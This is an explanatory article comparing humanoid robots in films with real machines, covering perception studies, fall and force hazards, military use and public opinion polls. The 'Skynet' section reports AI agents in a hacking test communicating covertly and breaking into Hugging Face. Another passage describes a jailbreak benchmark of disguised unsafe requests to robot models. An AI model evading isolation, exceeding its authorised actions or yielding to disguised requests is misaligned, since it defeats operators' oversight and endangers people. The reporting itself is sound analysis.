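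Tesla and Musk tried again to have the copyright claim thrown out, and failed in February 2026. They argued that the two images were not similar enough and that any use was fair. Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) explains why the judge let the claim go ahead. Alcon alleges copying both in showing the finished picture and in feeding the original still, or the whole film, into the image generator. The judge thought the second allegation plausible, partly because Tesla had earlier received a high-resolution copy of the still. He also thought that fair use depended on facts the court had not yet examined, and he has not ruled that Tesla copied anything.

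In November 2026 Alcon settled with Warner Bros. Discovery on undisclosed terms. Its case against Tesla and Musk continues, according to Zazoom's *Blade Runner 2049* (2026), an Italian summary of a report in *The Hollywood Reporter*.

People often mention the case in discussions of Tesla's robots, but the picture shows no recognisable robot. The man in the coat corresponds to K, a replicant policeman who hunts other replicants and looks completely human. The dispute is about the right to use the film's atmosphere to sell things.

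Advertisers don't seem to expect dark science fiction to frighten customers away. *Blade Runner 2049* is about a ruined world and enslaved artificial people, yet it apparently helps to sell cars. Alcon says that car companies bid against one another to be associated with the film, and that it had been discussing an exclusive deal with one of them. Alcon has an interest in making the film sound valuable, but Tesla's own request for the images supports the point.

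### What a more human look leads people to expect

A robot's appearance also gives people ideas about how it thinks. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, tested this with 180 people in Britain. Each participant saw a picture of one of three robots, all described identically as autonomous machines that help with housework. The robots were Toyota's Human Support Robot, a wheeled machine with a single arm; Nao, the small mechanical humanoid; and Nadine, an android that looks like a woman with dark hair.

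Participants wrote three words to describe their robot. They then read ten household actions, such as separating light and dark washing, and wrote how they would expect the robot to explain each one. The researchers sorted the 1,800 answers by whether they implied a mind. They counted "It saw creases in the fabric" as implying one, but not answers about sensors or programming.

| | Toyota robot | Nao | Nadine |
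|---|---|---|---|
| Human likeness, out of 100 | 10 | 46 | 97 |
| Explanations that implied a mind | 64% | 72% | 74% |
| "Eerie" or similar, out of 180 words | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| "Intimidating" or similar | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Female words, such as "lady" | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Robotic qualities, such as "programmed" | 39 | 24 | 17 |

People expected even the wheeled robot to explain itself mostly as if it had a mind. They expected this slightly more of robots with more human bodies, but the correlation was only 0.18 and could be due to chance, because the researchers ran about twenty such tests on the explanations without correcting for the number of tests. Only four answers had a robot mention feelings.

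The result for eeriness is stronger and would probably remain significant after a strict statistical correction. Eeriness also didn't rise gradually as the robots became more humanlike. Participants were no more likely to call Nao eerie than a machine with one arm and wheels, and the word only became common with Nadine. This agrees with the evidence that a head, arms and legs are not enough to disturb people. Robots with a visor instead of a humanlike face therefore seem unlikely to strike people as eerie.

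Hardly anyone called any of the robots intimidating, but photographs are a poor test of that. Nao is less than 60 cm tall and looks like a toy, and participants couldn't experience standing beside something the size of Atlas. The study also used only one robot at each level, so some of the differences may be due to Nadine in particular. The researchers describe the study as exploratory, and they collected the answers in November 2023, before most of the robots in the first table were on show.

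A smaller finding was that the more human the robot looked, the less often people expected it to explain an action by saying that its user had asked for it. Kopecka and Such suggest that people may be reluctant to talk to an eerie robot or to give orders to something that looks like a person. Either would be a problem for a company selling robot servants, and would give makers a reason to prefer plain-looking machines, apart from any fear of killer robots.

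### White robots and female ones

Participants used fifteen female words for Nadine and none for the other two, so people can apparently see a robot without a human face as having no gender. But hair length can be enough to suggest one. In *(S)he's Got the Look* (2012), Friederike Eyssel and Frank Hegel showed people the same robot head with short or long hair. People judged the short-haired version more suitable for tasks such as repairing things, and the long-haired one for tasks such as looking after children.

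Science fiction films often give their humanoids a gender. The false Maria in *Metropolis* misleads men by dancing for them, and the police in *Blade Runner* describe Pris as a "basic pleasure model". The machine sent to kill Sarah Connor in *The Terminator* has the body of a male bodybuilder. Among real robots, Hanson gave Sophia a woman's face, and XPeng gave the robot in its best-known demonstration a woman's body and walk, though it also plans other body shapes. Engineered Arts presents Ameca as having no gender.

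For *The Whiteness of AI*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2020) looked at real humanoid robots, voice assistants, stock pictures and films. They found that designers and film-makers usually make intelligent machines white, in the colour of the plastic and often in features and voice as well. White actors play the machines in *Metropolis*, *The Terminator* and *Blade Runner*. Cave and Dihal think this is partly because people in English-speaking countries treat white as the default and associate whiteness with intelligence, professional work and power. They also suggest that white machines let audiences picture a future of leisure in which people of colour don't appear even as servants.

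White plastic is weaker evidence than faces, voices and casting, because makers of fridges and telephones choose white too, for its clean look. The current robots are also more varied in colour than those Cave and Dihal described, with Optimus in gold and black and NEO in tan, grey or brown.

People can see race in a robot's colour. In *Robots and Racism* (2018), Christoph Bartneck and colleagues adapted an experiment in which participants play a police officer and must quickly decide whether to shoot. The pictures showed black and white people, and Nao robots coloured to match, holding either a gun or something harmless. With both people and robots, participants were quicker to shoot an armed black figure than an armed white one, and quicker to spare an unarmed white figure than an unarmed black one. When asked, most were also willing to say what race a robot was.

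If that result holds generally, a dark robot could seem more dangerous than a pale one with the same body, and neither the skull in *The Terminator* nor the uncanny valley would explain the difference. But it may not, because the bias disappeared when Arifah Addison, Bartneck and Kumar Yogeeswaran added a brown robot to the black and white ones in a 2019 follow-up. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with the full-sized robots now on the market.

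## Are real humanoid robots dangerous in the way the films show?

No humanoid robot on sale in late 2026 could hunt people as the Terminator does, but several could break a person's bones by falling on them. People who worry about being hunted by a robot may not think to stand clear of one that is about to fall.

*Terminator 2* returned to French cinemas in September 2026, 35 years after its release. In CNRS Le journal's *Terminator II avait-il raison ?*, two roboticists from France's national research centre compare the film with today's robotics. Boero (2026), in *Terminator 2 a 35 ans et ressort au cinéma*, summarises their assessment by saying that robots stumble and drones change war.

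The film's threat is easier to judge in parts. IRES's *Robotique 2017* (2017), a set of lecture slides from Toulouse, separates the self-aware network, Skynet, from the machines it commands, which include drones as well as humanoids with more than human strength. One of those humanoids would be as dangerous in reality as it is on screen only if somebody or something wanted people dead and the machine could handle whatever situation it encountered, keep going for days, and act without a person controlling it.

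### Does any robot want to hurt people?

The Terminator has a mission, but Skynet decided to exterminate humanity. A real robot with no aims of its own could be just as dangerous if someone hostile controlled it. No documented incident appears to involve a humanoid robot that decided for itself to hurt someone.

Videos of robots kicking people are poor evidence that the robots intend harm. A robot playing back a dance or martial arts routine will finish its kick whether or not a child has walked into range. *C'est ainsi que ca débute*, an article on the French software developers' site Developpez.com, describes videos of one robot kicking at what look like attackers and another kicking a child. Viewers compared the scenes to *The Terminator*, and the article quotes James Cameron as saying of AI that he warned people in 1984 and they didn't listen.

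In a clip from May 2025, a Unitree H1, an adult-sized humanoid, hangs from a small crane and thrashes so hard that it drags the stand along while two men back away. The team testing it said they had switched on its whole-body balancing software while its feet were off the ground. Such software relies on the floor pushing back, and without that it can make larger and larger corrections. The men were in real danger of being hit, but the robot had no intent to harm them, unlike the killer robots in films.

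### How capable are they?

The best recent result comes from car factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for turning camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The company tested it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany with Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik. The robot took metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time with nobody steering it.

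凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind didn't publish the number of trials, their length or the speed of the line. If the 96% success rate is for single parts and the errors are independent, the robot would fill a 20-part container without a mistake only 44% of the time (0.96^20). That would be promising for a trial, but a factory would still need someone to check the containers.

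Other tests cover a wider range of jobs. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, could control a simulated Unitree G1. Each model had five practice attempts at a task and could keep only its own notes and code. The testers then scored it on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded most often, in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

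The results varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano and at fitting a part onto a cart. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Real objects are also hard for robots to handle. 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a test by the robotics company XDOF in which Astra controlled a real two-armed robot through 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives DeepMind's results for some single tasks.

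| Task | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting car parts | Real humanoid on a production line | 96% |
| Closing a toolbox lid | Real robot | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug | Real robot | 75% |
| Ten household and factory tasks | Simulated humanoid | 61% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | Real robot | 52% |
| Sixteen two-handed tasks | Real pair of arms | 41% |

The Terminator steals vehicles, handles unfamiliar guns and repairs its own arm at the first attempt. A robot that can't put a plate in a rack is far less capable. However, these tests measure how useful a robot is, and doing harm takes much less skill. Even if it can't fold a towel, a robot that walks reliably and weighs as much as an adult can knock somebody down a flight of stairs.

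The gap in skill is also closing quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tests and reports the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of systems designed only for robots. Playground also says that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real machines remain unsolved. In XDOF's test, Astra doubled its predecessor's score of 19.6% from two months earlier, and it unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 attempts. The robots' clumsiness is therefore likely to become less reassuring.

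### Batteries and remote operators

A real humanoid robot chasing someone would have to stop for power within a few hours. In *Terminator 2*, Schwarzenegger's machine can run for 120 years on its power cell. According to their makers, Unitree's G1 runs for about two hours on a charge, 1X's NEO and Boston Dynamics' Atlas for about four, and Figure 03 for about five, though heavy work may shorten these times. Figure 03's battery holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours, so five hours means an average of 460 watts, about half the power of a small microwave oven. Atlas can change its own battery, which lets it work a whole shift, but only where someone has left charged batteries for it.

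Most real robots also cope badly with damage. About a decade ago, though, one experiment produced something like the Terminator's persistence. IBTimes UK's *This robot can adapt to injuries* describes a damaged walking robot that took about two minutes to find a new way to limp along. But that robot had six legs, and a humanoid that loses the use of one leg normally falls.

It is harder to establish how often the robots act on their own, because few companies publish how much of the work people do by remote control (teleoperation). When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried NEO in 2025, a person wearing a headset controlled everything it did, and it took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. 1X told early customers that its staff would take over for chores the robot hadn't yet learned. People also helped operate the Optimus robots at Tesla's "We, Robot" event.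 In a video from another Tesla event, in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus raises both hands to its head and topples backwards. Many viewers concluded that its operator had just taken off a headset.

The Mercedes-Benz trial shows that some humanoids now do narrow jobs without a remote operator. Those that have one can still cause harm, because the robot's behaviour depends on whoever has the controls, and a stranger may be looking around the owner's home.

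### What happens when a robot falls

Factory workers have long been able to stop a malfunctioning robot arm by pressing an emergency button, which cuts the power while brakes hold the arm in place. A humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors correct its balance many times a second, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto whoever pressed the button.

The energy of the fall depends on the robot's mass *m*, the strength of gravity *g* and the distance *h* that its centre of mass drops. For a 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 m:

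E = *mgh* = 60 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 470 joules

That is the energy of a 24 kg sack dropped from two metres. The European standard for industrial helmets, EN 397, tests shock absorption with a 5 kg weight dropped from one metre, or about 49 joules. A person under the robot wouldn't absorb all 470 joules, because much of the energy would go into the floor and the robot's own body, but even a fraction could cause a serious injury. Buyers can therefore judge this hazard better from a robot's weight than from its face. If their centres of mass dropped the same distance, the 30 kg NEO would fall with about 235 joules and the 90 kg Atlas with about 706.

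When a robot falls over, its head moves fastest. If the robot topples stiffly, like a stick 1.6 m long pivoting at its feet, its head hits the ground at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.6), or about 6.9 metres per second (25 km/h). This is a rough upper figure for a simple fall, because a real robot would bend and might put out its arms.

Engineers can program a humanoid to kneel or sit before it switches off. But the robot is still moving while it does this, and it needs working motors and software, which may be what has failed. In its first warehouse jobs, Agility's Digit avoided the problem by working in an area that people couldn't enter while it was running, but that wouldn't work in a kitchen.

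The existing rules for industrial robots are mostly written for machines that stay put when they lose power. Since 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been developing ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or on wheels. ISO usually allows up to three years to develop a standard, so this one could be published as late as 2028. It covers only workplaces, so it won't include requirements for robots in homes, such as how they must respond when a toddler grabs their leg.

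### Strong hands, weak passwords

A robot that can do useful lifting is strong enough to hurt people. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, suggests limits on how hard a machine may press on each part of the body. The limit is 65 newtons for the face, roughly the weight of a 6.6 kg object, and 140 newtons for the fingers. Boston Dynamics says that Atlas can lift 50 kg, which takes about 490 newtons. Software can limit the force when a person is near, if the robot detects the person. A closing elbow or knee can also trap a finger, even when the robot is moving slowly.

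In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company. He alleges that Figure dismissed him after he warned that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. According to his complaint, a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

Nobody appears to publish a count of injuries from humanoids or of the hours they work near people. Without both numbers, nobody can tell whether humanoids are more or less dangerous than, for example, forklift trucks. Videos of the robots can't replace these figures, because people share the alarming ones.

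Humanoid robots have no hostile aims of their own, but a hacker could use them to do harm. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up several Unitree robots, including the G1. An attacker within radio range could take complete control of a robot and then use it to infect other Unitree robots nearby. This spread from robot to robot is the closest that real humanoids have come to a film's robot revolt, though a person would have to start it.

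An attacker may not need to break in, since a robot that takes spoken instructions can be persuaded to act unsafely. In November 2026, DeepMind released a test for this called ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which consists of hundreds of unsafe requests disguised as routine ones. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that DeepMind gave a resistance of 99.5% for its model Gemini 4 Argon and 82% for an earlier robotics model, but didn't identify the higher figure as a score on this test. Neither figure is for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms at Mercedes-Benz. Even at 99.5% resistance, one disguised request in 200 would succeed, and an attacker can keep trying.

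Robots' cameras and microphones also threaten privacy, a danger that films rarely show, perhaps because a data transfer isn't exciting to watch. A home robot needs cameras to work, so it records the inside of the house, and with teleoperation an employee may be watching. 1X lets NEO's owners put rooms off limits and blur people in the operator's view. Researchers at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, found that the G1 was sending data about itself to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its owner.

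### Humanoids and drones in war

Armies could openly use humanoids for hostile purposes. CNRS Le journal's *Robots*, an older comparison of films and real machines, mentions that Amnesty International regularly accused Atlas of being a Terminator in the making. American military research money paid for the first Atlas, but the robot was meant for a disaster-rescue competition. In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility, Unitree and three other companies promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots, but the promise doesn't bind their customers or competitors.

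Some of those competitors want to sell to the military. *Time* reported in March 2026 that the American start-up Foundation had sent two of its Phantom humanoids to Ukraine for trials. Euronews' *Des robots humanoïdes au front dès 2027, selon leur PDG* (2026) reports a company chief's forecast that humanoids will be at the front from 2027. The chief executive has robots to sell, which is a good reason to predict an early date, and testing a robot is still far from using it to fight.

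Other armies have been more cautious about ground robots of any shape. At a French army exercise in 2025, the chief of staff, General Pierre Schill, called them complex and less developed, according to SpaceWar. They couldn't work effectively without drones overhead to guide them, and the army expected to use them first for carrying supplies. A humanoid must also balance on mud and rubble. Its shape helps it use doors, stairs and vehicles made for people, but a small drone can fly over obstacles and is cheap enough for an army to lose.

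CeSIA's *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions*, from a French AI safety organisation, compares the film's 2029 with the world of 2026 and says that drones now cause most deaths at the front in modern war. People still pilot many of these drones, so the deaths cannot all be attributed to autonomous weapons. But Numerama's *Robots tueurs autonomes* (2026) explains that armies already use some autonomy at every stage of an attack, from observing targets to striking them. The weapons closest to Skynet's are therefore mostly faceless flying machines, and the software that helps choose their targets has no body. The Toulouse slides give an earlier example in SKYNET, an American intelligence programme that searched telephone records for suspected terrorists. Its best-known problem was that it picked out innocent people as suspects.

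The United Nations held a conference on autonomous weapons in November 2026, but Olivier (2026) reports in *Qui décide de tuer quand une arme devient autonome ?* that any agreement will have to wait until 2028. The International Committee of the Red Cross had wanted binding rules much sooner. A treaty that covered only humanoid soldiers would exclude nearly all the weapons now in use.

### The case for taking Skynet seriously

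The comparison so far suggests that the films are far-fetched, but it has mostly concerned the Terminator's body. In the story, the body is only a tool, and the disaster begins when a computer system acts against the people who built it. The events of 2026 support the films on that point more than the current state of humanoid robots does.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which they carried out without robot bodies.

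The resemblance to Skynet is limited. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to harm anyone. The agents were also taking part in a hacking exercise, so they were already looking for ways to break into things. Still, the case shows that large numbers of software agents can pursue a goal by means their operators never approved. That risk lies in the software, so the fact that robots fall over is not a reason to dismiss it.

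Software and bodies may not stay separate, either. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the company's general-purpose model to a cheap robot arm, and it painted a recognisable Golden Gate Bridge. That model's successor led the test with the simulated humanoid. If companies put such models in charge of humanoids, any tendency the models have to work around restrictions could carry over to the robots. The robots would still run for a few hours on a battery and struggle with laundry, but their owners would need to know how the software behaves as well as how much the machine weighs.

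## What do people want from humanoid robots now, and does meeting one change their minds?

In polls from 2025 and 2026, most people would rather have a robot than a person carry heavy loads, but few want one to nurse them. They agree much less about how human a robot should look. Most have never met a humanoid robot, so their answers could change once they do.

### Lifting, cleaning and caring

The largest of these polls appears in *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026), from the measurement technology company Hexagon. In October and November 2025, the research firm Vitreous World asked 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries whether they would prefer a human or a robot to do particular jobs. Among adults, 68% chose a robot for lifting and moving heavy things and 52% for monitoring hazards. Only 12% chose a robot for looking after children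 or people who are old or ill, while 71% wanted a human.

Someone who would prefer a human carer might still accept a robot if no human was available. A robot carer could also help people stay in their own homes for longer. The technology ethicist Blay Whitby, whom Hexagon quotes, says that most people like the idea of technology that does this but reject the idea of a robot caring for them.

Hexagon has a commercial interest in the subject because it is developing a humanoid for industrial work, which Huang describes in *Hexagon Taps NVIDIA Robotics and AI Software to Build and Deploy AEON*. Its technology chief concludes from the poll that "the path to adoption runs through industry", which is where Hexagon hopes to sell its robot. The poll also defined a robot as any machine that carries out tasks alone or with human guidance, so the answers cover factory arms and delivery carts as well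 as humanoids.

An American survey by the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy and YouGov found a similar preference for robots that work away from people. Semafor reported that most respondents were comfortable with robots in a grocery shop's stock room or loading dock, but only 39% were comfortable with them at the self-checkout.

People are fairly open to having a robot at home if it does the chores. Nearly half of people in Germany could imagine using a humanlike robot for jobs such as vacuuming, putting away the shopping or cooking, according to dpa-AFX's *Fast jeder Zweite will Roboter im Haushalt helfen lassen* (2026). The consulting firm Altman Solon surveyed more than 1,000 American consumers for *Humanoid Home Robots* (2025). In that survey, 65% were interested in owning an advanced home robot, but about half worried about the safety of a human-sized one.

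In the same survey, 69% would not pay more than $5,000 for a home robot, and a quarter would not buy one at any price. Altman Solon gives $20,000 as the target price of the Figure 03 robot. Price alone could keep most people who like the idea of a home robot from buying one, even if they weren't afraid of it.

### How human should it look?

Hexagon found that adults slightly preferred machine-like robots (28%) to human-like ones (22%), while half chose neither. The preference was clearer in Britain, at 27% to 14%, according to TechRadar. Hexagon takes its result as a sign that function builds trust and appearance doesn't, but a question about which look people prefer can't show what builds trust.

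Altman Solon's poll seems to have found the opposite. Its American respondents much preferred humanoids to other home robots. They liked soft-looking models better than tall, imposing ones like Tesla's Optimus, which men found very appealing but other people hated. The two polls may not conflict, because a robot like Optimus has a human shape and a mechanical surface, so someone who likes it could call it either human-like or machine-like.

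A survey in Dubai used pictures to study people's views of a robot's shape separately from their views of its surface. *Public Acceptance of Cybernetic Avatars in the service sector* (Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,001 residents about robots that serve customers, partly on their own and partly under a human operator's control. Between December 2024 and February 2025, participants imagined an ideal future Dubai and said whether its service robots would have each of six appearances.

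| Appearance | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Robotic, with a very human shape | 61.1% |
| Cartoonish | 53.3% |
| Android | 50.4% |
| Robotic, with a less human shape | 42.6% |
| Android with visibly robotic parts | 41.2% |
| Animal | 39.0% |

If we leave out the cartoons and animals and order the other four categories by human likeness, approval rises to 61.1%, drops to 41.2% and recovers to 50.4%. This looks like Mori's uncanny valley, but the pictures may be responsible, as each category had only two. The android pictures showed Erica and Ibuki, real machines that Hiroshi Ishiguro and his colleagues designed, while designers made the others with the help of AI tools. Ibuki also looks like a child, and some people may not want a childlike robot serving customers.

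Ishiguro is one of the researchers, and Dubai's government-backed Future Foundation helped pay for the survey. The participants were unusually keen on robots, with 85% fairly or very positive about them. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers from six communities, so Emiratis made up 17% of the sample, about twice their share of the city's population. This matters for the android result because 69.4% of Emiratis accepted androids, compared with 33.3% of people from a group of countries that included the Philippines, China, Indonesia and Japan. In that group, 68.4% accepted cartoonish robots.

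### Reasons for and against androids

The Dubai survey also asked people to explain their answers about androids, and the researchers analysed replies from 505 supporters and 158 opponents. Many supporters thought a human appearance would make a robot more comfortable to talk to. Others expected better service, thought androids suited Dubai's futuristic image, or believed children would be less scared of a robot that looked like a person.

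Some opponents had the opposite reaction. One said that talking to a humanlike robot would feel like talking to a dead person, much like Mori's comparison with a corpse. Others worried about jobs, or wanted to be able to tell robots and people apart at a glance. Some had religious objections, including one who wrote that God created humans "and robots should not resemble us for that reason".

None of the eight main themes the researchers identified was about films. The wish to tell people from machines can be explained without *Blade Runner*, and the religious objection is much older than cinema.

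Opposition looks stronger in a survey by the company United Robotics, which covered nearly 8,000 people in the United States, Canada, France, Italy and Germany. Euronews Next reported that an average of 60% were uncomfortable with androids. Only 16% of the Dubai participants rejected them. The surveys covered different places and also asked different questions. A person can feel uncomfortable with androids and still expect to see them in an ideal city of the future.

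### A humanoid or a better vacuum cleaner?

Polls about home robots often leave out the alternative of a cheaper machine that does one job. Radka, Layne and Cakmak included it in *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*. For each of eight tasks, they used AI to make pictures of a humanoid and a special-purpose machine helping an older person. Forty people in the United States and Britain chose between the two machines. The table leaves out those who would accept either or neither.

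| Task | Chose the humanoid | Chose the special-purpose machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dressing | 22 | 13 |
| Cooking | 17 | 9 |
| Laundry | 16 | 12 |
| Managing medicines | 13 | 23 |
| Vacuuming | 8 | 25 |
| Climbing stairs | 10 | 28 |
| All tasks, asked separately | 15 | 18 |

The humanoid did badly against products that already exist, such as robot vacuum cleaners and stairlifts. It did better at dressing, cooking and laundry, where the special-purpose machine was still speculative. People seem to have compared the machines as tools, and many of their objections were practical, such as that the humanoid was bulky or a waste for simple jobs.

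In a second group of 36 people, about a fifth said a humanoid would be unacceptable overall. More people might object to a real product, because the researchers had told everyone to assume the robots were extensively tested and officially approved. Some participants mentioned this when explaining why they would feel safe.

The comments also suggest that a blank face can cause unease. The humanoid in the AI pictures had a dark panel for a face, and one participant disliked its "eerie black blank face". Another compared the face to a void and a security camera, and felt that it was collecting data about the family. Their unease about being watched is reasonable, because the panel on a real robot usually hides cameras.

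The second group saw photographs of nine real humanoids and disagreed about nearly all of them. Optimus was the most popular. Unitree's H1 appeared most often among people's three least favourite robots, yet ten people put it in their top three. One person thought the H1 was standing aggressively, and another thought 1X's NEO looked like "a human dressed as a robot". With so few participants, the comments are more useful for learning what can bother people than for estimating how many it bothers.

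### Are people calmer where robots are common?

Hexagon's *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026) bases the claim in its title on the same survey of nine countries. In Britain, 52% of adults said they felt worried that something might go wrong when they thought about robots, the highest figure in the survey. The British were also the least likely to have seen or used a robot in real life (30%). The Chinese were the most likely to have seen or used one (75%), and 63% were comfortable with having a robot at home, compared with 32% in Britain.

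But in China, 44% were worried, the same as in Germany and more than in India, Switzerland, Japan or South Korea, which was the least worried at 29%. If exposure were the main cause of calm, China should have been the least worried. Hexagon says anxiety and exposure are closely linked, but gives exposure figures only for Britain and China.

The exposure figures are also hard to interpret. Hexagon says 76% of Chinese adults and 56% of British adults consider AI chatbots to be robots, so some people who reported using a robot may have meant a chatbot. Others may have meant a robot vacuum cleaner. A country can also have many robots because its people already like them or because its government promotes them.

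Across the nine countries, 51% of adults chose hacking or misuse when asked what worried them most about robots at work, ahead of physical harm and job losses, both at 41%. Hexagon says this contradicts the assumption that people mostly fear losing their jobs or machines "going rogue". But it gives no figure for machines going rogue, so the published results don't show how common the fear depicted in *The Terminator* is.

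### The trouble with "until they meet one"

In *People Don't Want Humanoid Robots … Until This Happens*, Koetsier (2026) makes the boldest claim about contact, that scepticism "flips completely" when people meet a robot. The claim is based on a survey in which 78% of people were negative about humanlike robots. Among the small share who had interacted with a humanoid, 88% had a positive experience. This group was nearly three times as interested in buying one as people who had seen humanoids only in films or on television.

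The summary doesn't include the pollster's name or the number of people questioned. The sample size matters because so few respondents had met a humanoid. If 50 had, for example, the usual margin of error on the 88% would be about nine percentage points either way.

The 78% and the 88% also come from different questions. A visitor to a trade fair can enjoy shaking hands with a robot and still think that robots will destroy jobs. That person could count towards both figures without having changed their mind.

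The difference in buying interest between people who have met a humanoid robot and people who haven't could appear even if meeting one had no effect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 are technology enthusiasts. Half the enthusiasts and 10% of everyone else want to buy a humanoid. Enthusiasts go to robot shows and work for technology companies, so 30 of them have met a humanoid, compared with 20 of the other 900 people. If meeting one changes nobody's mind, 34% of the people who have met a humanoid want to buy one, compared with about 13% of those who haven't.

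Of the 50 people who have met a humanoid robot, 15 enthusiasts and 2 others want to buy one, or 34%. Of the 950 who haven't, 35 enthusiasts and 88 others want to buy one, or about 13%. Interest is 2.6 times as high among those who have met a robot, although in this example the meeting changed nobody's mind. Meeting a robot may also have persuaded some people in the real survey, but the comparison can't separate that effect from the difference in who goes to see robots.

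People who have experience with robots aren't always enthusiastic about humanoids, either. Radka and colleagues asked six disabled people who already used assistive robots at home whether they would like a humanoid to help with everyday tasks. All six said no. One compared the idea to making a car drive itself by putting a humanoid in the driver's seat. Six people can't represent disabled people in general, but they knew far more than most survey respondents about living with a robot.

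### Before and after four minutes with a robot

A better test is to survey the same people before and after they meet a robot. Park, Van de Zande and colleagues did this for *Pop-Up Encounters with Spot* (2026) at a free exhibition in an American shopping mall in the summer of 2025. Visitors used a simple controller to drive Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, around obstacles, typically for three and a half minutes. Before and after their turn, 753 people rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would be encountering a robot in various places.

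Comfort rose in every setting, with the largest increase, 0.46 points, for robots outdoors or at a disaster. For a robot at home, the average rose 0.21 points from 3.31, equivalent to one person in five moving up one step on the scale. That is a real improvement, but far from a complete change of mind.

Some of the increase may have come from the setting. Participants had just enjoyed themselves, staff were nearby, and participants could probably guess which answer would please the researchers. The study had no comparison group that spent the time doing something else. Participants made up only about 7% of the exhibition's 10,943 visitors, and people who were afraid of the robot were free not to queue.

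People who had watched others drive Spot while they queued were no more comfortable before their own turn than people who hadn't. If that result is right, seeing a robot work is not enough to reassure people, contrary to Hexagon's advice about visibility. Controlling the robot may be what helps, but people who meet a humanoid in a shop or a warehouse usually won't be controlling it. Spot also looks like a dog, so the study can't show whether people would get used to a humanoid as easily.

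### When the robot is a letdown

Horstmann and Krämer's survey suggested that films can also make people expect too much of real robots. Respondents who expected greater skills were more ready to see robots become part of society and their own lives. Part of the public's interest may therefore depend on abilities that robots don't have yet.

For *A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head*, Heisler, Randecker and Becker-Asano (2026) put an android head called Kim in a Stuttgart tourist office, building authority and library for several days each in May and June 2025. Visitors switched on a microphone and asked a question. The software transcribed the question, sent it to an OpenAI language model, converted the reply to speech and generated matching lip movements.

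All these steps took time, and 10 of the 49 people who filled in a questionnaire complained about the slow replies. Only five called Kim uncanny, while seven described it as funny, nice or innovative. Androids in films normally answer as quickly as an actor can speak, so a long pause may seem like a fault even when the answer is good. Still, visitors rated Kim's usefulness at 7.0 out of 10 on average at the tourist office and 7.7 at the library.

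Probably more than five people found Kim creepy, since the count includes only those who mentioned it in their comments, and anyone disturbed by the head could walk past. Nine of the 49 had come specially to see it. The researchers also didn't ask about people's attitudes beforehand, so they couldn't tell whether meeting Kim had changed them.

A humanoid's mistakes can damage people's trust more than its delays. In the brain study *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) found that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid that makes errors, especially if it is expressive in conversation. An expressive face may lead people to expect competence, so errors surprise them more.

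In a theoretical article summarised in idw's *Beginn einer wundervollen Freundschaft* (2026), Katharina Kühne and two colleagues at the University of Potsdam similarly argue that making a robot more humanlike can backfire if the robot doesn't meet the expectations this raises. They think moderately humanlike robots tend to get the best reactions. If they are right, even an android with perfect skin and eyes may disappoint people, because they will expect it to understand them as well as a person would.

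Meeting a real robot can both relieve and disappoint people. In *The Good, The Bad, The Weird* (Bruckenberger, Weiss and colleagues, 2013), people who met one adjusted both their fears and their expectations. The robotics researcher Michael Szollosy, quoted by Hexagon, says that people who meet a small, friendly robot often realise it isn't going to take over the world. They may also realise that it isn't going to cook dinner. In Park and colleagues' study, fewer participants wanted a robot to cook after driving Spot (9.0%, down from 15.1%), and more wanted one for entertainment or play (19.4%, up from 7.5%).

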